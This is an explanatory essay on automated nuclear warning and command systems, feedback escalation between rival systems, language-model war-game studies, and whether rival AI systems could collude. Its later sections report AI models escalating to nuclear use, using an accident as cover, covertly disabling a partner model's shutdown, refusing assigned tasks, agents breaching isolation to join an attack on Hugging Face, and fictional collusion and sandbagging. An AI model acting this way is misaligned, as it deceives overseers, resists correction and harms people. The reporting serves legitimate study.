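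Satellites and radars come close to this independence. Sunlight on clouds might trigger a false alarm from a satellite's heat sensor, and the Moon has triggered one from a radar, but neither should trigger both at once.

This gain disappears if one faulty computer produces the alarms on both displays. The displays will always agree, so the second adds no evidence, and the chance that the alarm is real is still about 1 percent. Even if the sensors are otherwise independent and the computer puts a false attack on both displays on only 1 day in 10,000, the chance falls from 91 percent to about 9 percent. If the fault is as rare as a real attack, the chance is still only about 47 percent.

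SAC and the Pentagon received false warnings through NORAD in June 1980. They could check the warnings because some satellite and radar data reached them directly, on separate lines. Data from the other sensors, including the radar in Greenland, reached them only through NORAD. Before the June alarms, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force at any sign of a missile attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's report with the direct data first.

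A crisis also makes leaders more likely to believe an alarm. If they think there is a 1 percent chance of an attack on a particular day, a single alarm from the same sensor raises that to 91 percent. The sensor is no more accurate than before, so if leaders overestimate the chance of an attack beforehand, they will also overestimate the chance that the alarm is real. Petrov could dismiss his alarm partly because he did not expect an attack. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the American alarms, warned that officials might have been jumpier in 1979 or 1980 if relations with Moscow had been worse or if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests.

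### Would a machine have done worse?

People also caused some of these alarms. The Soviet commander who ran the training attack did so to impress a visitor, and someone apparently failed to pass on Norway's notice. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet rocket forces. One centre put its unit on alert, and the rest recognized the mistake.

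The record also favours people because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might leave nobody to study it. Five successes are weak evidence, since people who misjudged one serious alarm in ten would still have a 59 percent chance of getting five in a row right (0.9⁵). Many errors may also be missing from the record. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept count before June 1980.

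A better machine could have rejected most of the famous alarms. A program could have compared NORAD's message with the direct sensor data in 1980, or ignored echoes from the Moon in 1960. GAO considered the 1979 and 1980 failures preventable. Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but had been refused the money. Afterwards it got a $16 million test centre and added software to check outgoing messages for errors.

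But engineers made these improvements after people had caught the errors. In March 1980 NORAD's commander assured the Air Force that strict safeguards would prevent another incident like the one in November 1979, but the chip failed less than three months later. Defense Secretary Harold Brown then warned Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction" might cause another false alert. A person can sometimes doubt an alarm for a reason no designer foresaw, while a program needs a suitable check in place before the error occurs.

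The danger of removing people therefore depends on what evidence the machine would require before firing. A machine that launched on NORAD's processed warning alone could have started a war in 1979 or 1980. One that required satellites and radars to agree, through separate computers, would probably not have launched in either year. A system that also required nuclear explosions on its own territory, as Perimeter did, would not have fired in any of these cases.

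The cases do not show that a person will always catch a mistake. Soviet operators were sceptical partly because their equipment was unreliable, so better equipment could make people more likely to believe the next false alarm. The cases also do not show how people would judge an alarm during a war, because they all happened in peacetime.

In the film, Colossus both decides whether the country is under attack and responds. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping those jobs under separate commanders. In June 1980 that separation let SAC ask NORAD whether it could see any missiles.

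## What happens when automated systems on both sides react to each other?

Two automated systems that react to each other can turn a small alarm into a large one, even if both work as designed and share no goal. NORAD's faulty chip in June 1980 alarmed only the American side. The danger would have been greater if Soviet sensors had detected American bombers starting their engines and Soviet forces had gone on alert, because American sensors could then have detected real Soviet activity. Specialists use the term "coupling" for a link through which one side's alert or action triggers a response in the other side's system. Unlike Colossus and Guardian, which join forces deliberately, coupled systems need no contact except through their sensors.

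### Alerts that feed each other

Paul Bracken, an American political scientist, described the problem in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), a few years before Borning wrote about the superpowers' forces as a single system. Both countries had spent decades improving their sensors and connecting them more closely to their weapons. Each could detect small changes in the other's readiness and respond quickly. Bracken argued that these improvements had in effect joined the two command systems, so that each side's alert could heighten the other's.

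Many precautions look like preparations for an attack. Bombers leave their usual bases, submarines put to sea and leaders move to shelters, whether a country fears a first strike or is planning one. Bracken compared the danger to the summer of 1914, when one European army's mobilization gave its neighbours a reason to mobilize too.

In October 1973, a Soviet alert led to a wider American one, but the loop went no further. During the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet Union put airborne divisions on alert, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Nixon that he might have to act in the region alone. Late on 24 October, Nixon's advisers raised American forces around the world to DEFCON 3, the middle of a five-step scale of readiness. Soviet leaders chose not to respond with a higher alert of their own, and the crisis eased the next day. There was no clear case during the Cold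 War in which both superpowers kept raising their nuclear alerts in response to each other, so Bracken's mechanism was plausible, but he had little direct evidence of its strength.

### How feedback makes an alarm grow

A simple model with invented numbers shows why the strength of each side's reaction matters. Let x be side A's level of alert and y be side B's. Side A receives a signal s, such as a false alarm, and also reacts to any alert it detects on side B. Side B has no alarm of its own and reacts only to A. The numbers a and b measure how strongly each side reacts:

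x = s + a·y

y = b·x

Putting the second equation into the first gives

x = s/(1 − a·b).

Suppose s is 1 and each side reacts with half the alert it sees, so a = b = 0.5. A goes to 1 and B to 0.5. A then rises to 1.25, B to 0.625, and A to 1.31. Each increase in A is a quarter of the one before, so A settles at about 1.33.

If a and b are both 0.9, A's alert level settles at 5.26 and B's at 4.74. Each side still responds with slightly less than it sees, which its commanders might well call moderate. But 81 percent of A's alert level now comes from B's reactions to A's own earlier alerts.

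Once a·b reaches 1, the alerts no longer settle. With a = b = 1, A's alert rises by 1 every round. With a = b = 1.1, each increase is bigger than the last, and A passes 10 in the fifth round. Real forces have a highest level of alert, and the next step is an attack.

Each side controls only one of the two numbers. If A reacts strongly (a = 2) but B reacts weakly (b = 0.4), A still settles at 5. If B doesn't react at all, A stays at 1, which is roughly what happened when Soviet leaders let the 1973 alert pass. A military that tests only its own system learns only one number, so it cannot tell from those tests whether the pair is stable.

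In the model, discovering a mistake may not be enough to bring the alerts down. Suppose A's officers find the fault and s drops to zero. If a = b = 0.9, both alerts then fall by 19 percent every round and soon fade. If a·b = 1, they stay where they are, and if a·b is above 1, they keep rising, because each side is now reacting to the other's real preparations.

Human delay affects how long the alerts take to settle, but not the level at which they settle. With a = b = 1.1, the alerts would take 100 minutes to pass 10 if officers spent 20 minutes on each round, and five seconds if machines completed a round every second. In June 1980 the American command posts recognized the false warning within minutes. Officers would still have been in their first round by then, but the machines' alerts would have passed 10 hundreds of rounds earlier.

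The extra time helps only if people use it to check the alarm, call the other side or decide to react less. In 1914 the armies took days to mobilize, and war still broke out. Frightened people may also react more strongly than a program would, which raises a or b. The model reduces an alert to one number and leaves out much else, including the possibility that forces disregard small changes and react sharply to large ones.

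### Accidents in tightly linked systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought serious accidents were bound to happen in systems that were both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily detect. In a tightly coupled system, each event follows the last too quickly for anyone to step in, as when one driver brakes in a line of bumper-to-bumper cars.

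Perrow also argued that safety devices can cause accidents, because each added part can interact with the others in new ways. The false warning of June 1980 fits this description, because it began in the messages NORAD sent to test its communication lines.

Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases took place during the Cuban missile crisis, on the night of 25 October 1962. A guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence. He also set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases too. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off instead. The pilots had heard that there would be no drills during the alert, so they believed war had begun. They were on the runway when an officer stopped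 them.

The alert made this accident more dangerous because it had put armed aircraft at the end of a runway and led the pilots to take any alarm seriously. In the feedback model, this is one way a high alert can produce a new s. Soviet observers who saw the interceptors take off would not have known that a bear had caused the alarm.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had a more hopeful theory. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and fast but have few serious accidents. They credited leaders who put safety first, several people checking the same thing, constant training, and organizations that learn from their mistakes. Sagan had expected the nuclear record to support them, but he found many close calls and a habit of hiding or explaining away errors. The Berkeley group could still point out that none of those close calls had led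 to an accidental nuclear war.

The people who ran the American warning system learned from its errors, but mostly one fault at a time, as the alarms of 1979 and 1980 showed. Learning how the two sides' systems affect each other is harder, because each military holds only part of the evidence and normally keeps its mistakes secret from the other. They would need to compare records to find out how one side's accident had looked on the other side's screens.

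### Flash wars

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has written two books on military AI, calls the fast version of this danger a "flash war". In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he asked whether military systems might interact so quickly that people would struggle to control the escalation. He compares this to the stock market, where programs trade in milliseconds.

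On 6 May 2010, automated selling in American markets drove prices down, which set off more automated selling. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the losses at about $1 trillion. The market recovered most of them the same day. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which suspend trading when a price moves too fast. The center warns that interacting military AI could escalate as the selling did, and Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no circuit breakers.

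A flash war would be worse than a flash crash in two respects. A stock exchange can halt every trader at once because they all trade under its rules, but no authority stands above two nuclear powers. A market can also recover by the afternoon, while countries could not recover from a war that quickly. But the comparison also exaggerates the danger, because the trading programs already had permission to trade, while American nuclear forces wait for an order from the President. Bombers and missiles also take minutes or hours to reach their targets, so attacks and counterattacks within seconds are easier to imagine between air defences, drones or cyber weapons than between nuclear forces.

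States can partly limit the risk of automated systems reacting to each other by agreement. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, which makes a test less likely to look like an attack. But a notice only helps if it reaches the radar operators, and Norway's notice of its 1995 research rocket launch probably did not reach Russia's.

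*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, summarizes fears that go beyond speed. One is that planners will rely on AI recommendations that they cannot inspect and that fail in unfamiliar situations. In that case, people would still make each decision, and the two sides might escalate over days instead of seconds.

### RAND's game with automated forces

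RAND, the research institute where Kahn had worked, used a war game to look for such effects. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes the game, which was set in a future crisis in East Asia. People played the governments, commanded crewed and uncrewed forces, and chose how much autonomy to give the machines.

Players used those settings as signals. Giving the machines more freedom to act showed resolve, as throwing away the steering wheel does for the driver in Schelling's example. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation the players had not intended. Each player had a sensible reason for handing over control, but in the feedback model that choice makes the reaction stronger and the rounds shorter.

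Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. A system that detects every increase in the other side's alert level but misses the decreases would stay on high alert after the other side had stood down. An article by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation concludes more broadly that people will have to deter machines as well as each other, and that machines will have to deter both people and other machines.

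The game is more useful for identifying possible dangers than for measuring them. RAND called the report exploratory and limited it to conventional conflict, so the players' machines did not control nuclear retaliation. The autonomous forces existed only in the game's rules, and its designers decided how fast and how literally they would respond. Another group of players might have chosen safer settings. Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios and studying real cases in which autonomous weapons hit friendly forces or civilians.

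### The first simulations with language models

Researchers can use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to study how automated decision-makers react to each other without scripting their responses. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models. In each simulation, a single model played eight countries for 14 days and chose among 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The prompt stated that the model's actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. The researchers ran each model 10 times in each of three scenarios: a neutral one, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack.

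GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions. In the neutral scenario, about 0.2 percent of the actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were nuclear, or roughly one per simulation for GPT-3.5. About 7 percent of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear, and it justified one attack with "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4-Base had not gone through the training on human feedback that makes models more cautious.

The gradual changes are more directly relevant to how automated systems react to each other. All five models escalated at first, and none showed a clear de-escalation over the two weeks. Their countries kept building up their militaries, even in the neutral scenario. But a single model played all eight countries in each simulation, so the experiment could not show whether a model less prone to escalation would have restrained a more aggressive one.

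In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied that users could fix much of the problem themselves. They reran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48 percent.

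Elbaum and Panter considered their choice of model a hard test, because a larger model with more safety training should be easier to restrain. But they ran only 10 simulations for each change, and they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. If fewer than 50 words can restrain a model that much, other wording just as short might make it more aggressive, and neither government would know what the other had written.

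### Newer models against each other

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. Each announced an intention and then chose an action from a ladder that ran from surrender to full nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention.

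In all but one of the games (95 percent), at least one side crossed what Payne calls the threshold of tactical nuclear use. That figure may overstate actual use because it seems to count every action above a certain score, and the ladder ranks threats of strategic attack above limited nuclear strikes. Full nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident.

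The accidents came from a rule that gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. This rule brings the games close to Bracken's problem. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and the rule turned both into all-out war. Models did not always try to undo the damage. Claude once reasoned that its accident could provide cover for a deliberate escalation.

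Threats seldom made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. The same scenario could end very differently depending on who played it. In a crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini played for 16 turns and reached threats of strategic attack. GPT-5.2 and Claude played for 19 turns and reached a lower level, though still above the nuclear threshold. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. These results fit the feedback model if GPT-5.2 reacted weakly and the other two reacted strongly, but one game per pairing is little evidence.

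GPT-5.2 was less restrained when it faced a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Its win rate rose from zero in the open-ended games to 75 percent in those with deadlines. Opponents predicted restraint from its earlier behavior and misjudged it when that behavior changed. Payne warns that only some scenarios had deadlines, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the story.

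### One question, many wordings

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test by researchers at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, used single questions instead of games. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every version of every scenario five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to advise a real nuclear-armed state either to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

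Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of these answers, and Claude never chose it. Nuclear threats were more common. Threats and use combined ranged from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The nuclear share depended heavily on the country in the question. Averaged over all models, it was 31 percent when the advice was for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The share rose significantly for three models, by at most 8 percentage points, when sentences were added saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike.

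Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found much larger effects from the language of the prompt. Nine models advised an invented country, the only one with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a board game. A launch would win at once and the other side could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. When the two countries were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. When its side was already winning, the rates were 40 percent in English and zero in Japanese. GPT-5.2 and three other models recommended a launch nearly every time in every language.

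Touchent then told Claude which language to reason in. In the game Claude was already winning, the launch rate with an English prompt was 40 percent when the prompt had no such instruction. It was 37 percent when Claude was told to reason in Japanese, and 93 percent when it was told to reason in English, even though that instruction seemed redundant.

| Study | What the models did | Number of runs | Nuclear result |
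|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | One model played eight countries for 14 days | 150 simulations | None by GPT-4 or Claude 2.0; about 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2; about 7% by GPT-4-Base |
| Payne | Two players led rival nuclear powers | 21 games | Threshold of tactical use crossed in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Each model answered multiple-choice questions | About 380,000 answers on four nuclear topics | Use in under 2% of escalation answers; threat or use in 8–23% |
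| Touchent | Each model made the last move in a game that a launch would win | 30 for each model, scenario and language | Launch in 0–100% of runs, depending on all three |

The percentages in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the models by danger. GPT-5.2's behavior varied across the three studies that included it, so no single rate describes how it behaves in a nuclear crisis. It nearly always launched in Touchent's game, almost never chose nuclear use in the multiple-choice test, and behaved differently depending on the deadline in Payne's games.

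### What the simulations leave out

The rules of some of these games reward escalation. In Payne's game, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they treated any concession as fatal to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding lost the player territory and brought it closer to defeat.

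The instructions pushed in the same direction. Payne described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. He answers that every model played both leaders and kept its own style. That is a fair reply to the claim that the roles explain the differences between models, but it does not show that the overall level of nuclear use would be as high under other rules. Touchent deliberately made launching the winning move, to see which models would still hold back.

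Nothing real was at stake in the games, either. Payne thinks the fear of nuclear war helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that a language model may reason about such a war without that fear. But people in war games also know that no one will die, and some of the human groups in the games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer launched nuclear attacks. The right standard for judging a model in a game is therefore how people behave in the same game, not the absence of nuclear war since 1945.

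Researchers have little evidence of that kind. Rivera and colleagues write that people in similar games tend to be more cautious than their models were. They also cite Emery's earlier finding that war games with heavy computer automation led to nuclear use more often. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive, but that game had no nuclear options. Payne's games had no human players. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a very large group of them.

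There is also no evidence that any government intends to let a language model decide on a launch. Payne says no one proposes it, and Jensen and colleagues do not endorse it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident about the future. They argue that a race for better AI would leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and that a weaker state losing ground might find automation attractive.

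Advice from models is a more likely route. Rivera and colleagues worry that leaders who come to rely on a model may carry out its proposals with little thought. If this happened in two rival capitals, the countries could react more strongly to each other even though a person approved every order. The advice might also depend on chance. On 24 percent of the escalation questions in Jensen's test, a model chose a nuclear option in some of its five answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A government could check its own model for this by asking the same question several times, but it could not check its rival's.

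## Could rival AI systems cooperate against the people who built them?

AI systems can cooperate in ways that people have forbidden, but there is no public evidence that systems belonging to rival states have done so. The clearest case involved systems at a single company, OpenAI. In July 2026 it was testing many agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages anyway, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

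To join against people as Colossus and Guardian did, rival machines would need four things: a channel between them, enough mutual understanding to use it, a shared interest that people oppose, and grounds for each to trust that the other would keep its side of a bargain. By contrast, two forces can escalate by accident without any shared interest or trust.

### A channel and a common language

In the film, the two governments link the machines themselves. Real launch computers would have no such link unless somebody built one or the barriers around them failed. Barriers do fail, as they did at OpenAI, but the agents there were all running on one company's equipment. Hostile states keep their launch systems on separate networks, and each watches for intrusions by the other. A more likely link is one that people open for a good reason, such as letting AI systems help diplomats negotiate.

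Rival AI systems could now understand each other much more easily than the machines in the film did. Colossus and Guardian start with the multiplication table because they have nothing else in common. Today's language models have learned from much of the same human writing and could use English.

A well-known story about two machines inventing their own language comes from research that Facebook described in June 2017. The researchers built programs that bargained over a small collection of books, hats and balls. Each program had its own values for the items and could not see the other's. The programs first learned from thousands of negotiations between people, then practised with each other, earning points for good deals. The practice did not reward proper English, so their messages drifted into repetitive strings of English words. The researchers wanted programs that could bargain with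 people, so they changed the training to keep the language readable.

A month later, news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down an AI because it had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called this coverage irresponsible and explained that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI.

The programs' language did drift, but not to conceal anything, and the researchers had the full record. One team had also trained the programs together until their odd phrases became useful to both, whereas an American and a Russian military system would have had no such joint training.

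### How two programs could trust each other

A channel and a common language would also let the machines lie to each other. Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In this version, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
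| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. If they play only once, both defect and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. For two machines plotting against their owners, defecting might mean letting the other machine act first and then siding with the humans.

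In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program to make the choice, and each program can read the other's code first. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes this as an ordinary equilibrium in the larger game of choosing which program to play.

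The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program detects the difference and defects, so B gets at most 1. B therefore has no reason to switch, and neither does A. The idea predates its name. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in papers by McAfee from 1984 and Howard from 1988.

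*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If both programs always defect, neither player gains by changing only its own program. Readable code therefore makes stable cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

The rule about identical code is also fragile. If one programmer adds a comment, the two programs no longer match and both defect, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does. Engineers in two rival countries would never write identical programs by chance.

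*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without having identical code. Each program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. This looks circular when two such programs meet, because each one's choice depends on the other's.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. Suppose a formal system can prove that a certain statement is true if it is provable. By the theorem, the system can also prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it existed, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The formal system can verify that reasoning, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

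The two programs can be written quite differently, and neither will cooperate with an opponent that defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends this kind of result to programs with only limited time to search for a proof.

Programs can also predict each other by simulation. But if A runs B's code and B's code runs A's, the chain of simulations never ends. Each program can avoid this by cooperating without running a simulation in, say, 5 percent of cases and otherwise copying whatever the simulated opponent does. The chain then ends after about 20 steps on average. A player who submits a program that always defects would get 5 in 5 percent of cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2, compared with 3 from cooperating.

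Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that programs of this kind treat two opponents alike if they act alike, however their code is written. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a program that simulates its opponent can cooperate with one that searches for proofs. In theory, two machines designed on different principles could therefore cooperate.

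### Why secret systems would struggle

All these results assume that each program can read the code the other will actually run. Military systems hardly meet that condition, since no government would show its enemies the source code, as Schwartz and Horowitz observed.

Machines that can communicate might send each other their code without asking permission. But the receiving machine could not tell whether that code actually controlled the missiles, because a machine planning betrayal could send a trustworthy program and run a different one.

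The proof-based method might also fail for modern language models, even if they exchanged their code honestly. A model's behavior depends on billions of numbers set during training, called its weights, and nobody knows how to prove from those numbers that it will keep a promise.

Similarity could replace a full proof. A program dealing with a close copy of itself has some reason to expect the copy to choose as it does. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* develops the idea that cooperation can make sense with opponents that are similar but not identical. Similarity helps copies of one model cooperate much more than it helps two systems that different countries built in secret.

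Repeated dealings are another source of trust, and they do not require readable code. Suppose that after each round there is a probability d of another one, and that each machine cooperates until the other defects, then defects from then on. With the payoffs in the table, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − d) to each machine. Defecting at once is worth 5 + d/(1 − d), because the machine gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

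3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), which means d ≥ 0.5.

Two machines that have at least an even chance of meeting again could learn to cooperate in small matters. Seizing control of two countries would be different, because the stakes would be much higher and a machine that was betrayed might never get a chance to retaliate.

### Cooperation that people want

In this theory, machines can cooperate without working against people. The payoffs in the table can belong to the machines' owners, in which case two programs that reach 3 and 3 serve both countries better than two that reach 1 and 1. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* presents this improvement as the promise of the field.

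The automated systems of nuclear rivals could also cooperate with their governments' approval, by keeping each other from overreacting to false alarms. In 1995, for example, a Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket. Automated systems that could exchange reliable launch data might have identified it in seconds.

Cooperation between rivals is harmful when they gain at the expense of someone outside the arrangement. Two shops that agree to keep prices high both gain, and their customers pay more. Rival AI systems would be cooperating against people only if they had an interest of their own that their owners opposed, so writers on this subject mainly disagree about whether such an interest would arise.

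### The bargain in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about the future of AI, contains the best-known modern version of the union between Colossus and Guardian. It follows a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In one of its two endings, the race continues until both countries have superintelligent systems and large stocks of advanced weapons. In 2029 the governments reach what looks like a peace agreement, which AI systems help negotiate.

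The real bargain is between the machines. Neither has the goals its builders intended, and they agree on a new system, Consensus-1, that inherits the distorted values of both. People believe they have avoided a war. In 2030, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone.

This story meets the four conditions more believably than *Colossus* does. The governments open the channel because they want peace, the machines speak human languages, and both machines want to escape human control. A joint successor also reduces the need for trust, because each side can put its interests into the new machine instead of relying on the other's promises. But the machines win by deceiving people and never rule by threatening to launch nuclear weapons, so this ending is only partly a Forbin scenario.

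*AI 2027 Response* finds the bargain implausible because one system is much more powerful than the other and the two would have trouble negotiating. A system that expects to win anyway has little reason to share, and the weaker one could do little to enforce a deal. But if the weaker Chinese system could expose the plot or start a ruinous war, the American one might prefer to give it a small share.

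In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's Agent-4 designs its own successor, Agent-5. *AI 2027 Response* also argues that Agent-4 might be reluctant to do this without strong guarantees about Agent-5's goals, and might deliberately hold back its work. A system that cannot be sure of a successor it designs alone would have even less reason to trust one it designs with a rival.

Another objection in the response is that *AI 2027* has too few competitors. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario on the AI Futures blog, gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals one month behind it. More competitors would give a misaligned system more potential partners, but also more systems that might reveal its plans.

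### Drexler's case against collusion

Eric Drexler, who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that people can readily avoid collusion even among superintelligent systems. In his view, much of the fear comes from imagining AI as a single agent with one set of goals. People could instead build what he calls "open agencies", in which many AI systems play different roles under human guidance. One system might propose plans, another look for flaws in them, and a third estimate their effects.

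Systems with different training, information and tasks have no default reason to share goals. If a system's job is to find mistakes, reporting another system's deception is part of doing that job well. To conspire with it, other systems would first have to reveal their plans, which it might then report. A dishonest accountant takes a similar risk by approaching an auditor from another firm.

An example with invented numbers shows why variety among the systems matters. Suppose a plot needs ten systems to stay silent, and each has a 20 percent chance of exposing it. If their choices are independent, the plot stays secret about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). If all ten are copies that always make the same choice, it stays secret 80 percent of the time, and adding more copies would not lower that figure.

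Drexler quotes the objection that dividing AI into separate services will either leave out the heart of intelligence or produce a part intelligent enough to bring back the whole problem of controlling AI. He replies that this confuses two of his ideas. His argument about collusion assumes no limit on how intelligent the parts are.

His reply answers the objection as stated but leaves open how often systems with different tasks will share an interest. Instrumental convergence could give two systems with very different goals the same reason to resist being switched off. Builders might also give systems a shared interest by accident, for example by using the same program to grade them all.

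Nuclear command systems in rival states would fit Drexler's argument unusually well. They would have different builders and information, and each government would design its system to protect itself from the rival state. The two systems might both benefit from escaping human control, but each would also be a serious danger to the other.

### Models that protect other models

In 2026 Potter, Song and colleagues at two University of California campuses tested whether AI models would protect each other without being asked. A model had to grade another model's work or manage a server that held the other model's weights. If it did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. The first model could learn from company records how well the two had worked together (Kahn 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*).

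All seven models in the study protected the other model from shutdown at significant rates, some covertly. In 99.7 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a partner it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually acted openly, by refusing the task and calling the shutdown unethical. The models also protected partners with a bad record, though less often.

These results are harder to attribute to the prompt than some earlier ones. Google DeepMind had found that models schemed to save themselves mainly when their instructions stressed the importance of completing a goal, and hardly ever without such language. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language and that nobody on the team knew why the models behaved this way. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) notes that the researchers define the behavior by its results and claim no consciousness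 or social motive behind it.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated parts of the study with five of the models. It confirmed that models protect other models, and do so more when the partner has a good record. Its 50 runs for each combination of model, task and partner were too few to confirm the size of the effect. The results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original figures by more than 20 percentage points, possibly because Google had changed the model in the meantime.

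The replication also replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Across the four models compared, protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI, which counts against the idea that the models were siding with machines against people. They may have learned a general reluctance to harm a colleague and applied it where they had been told not to, but the behavior still interferes with human control, whatever its cause.

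Neither study tested a bargain between models. The protected model did nothing in return, and probably had no information about the help. The researchers also wrote the records of past cooperation, some of them very friendly, whereas two rival military systems would have a history of threatening each other.

### The Hugging Face agents

The agents at OpenAI helped each other on a scale that nobody had planned. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness. This was impossible in an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks,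 which the test's designers had not intended.

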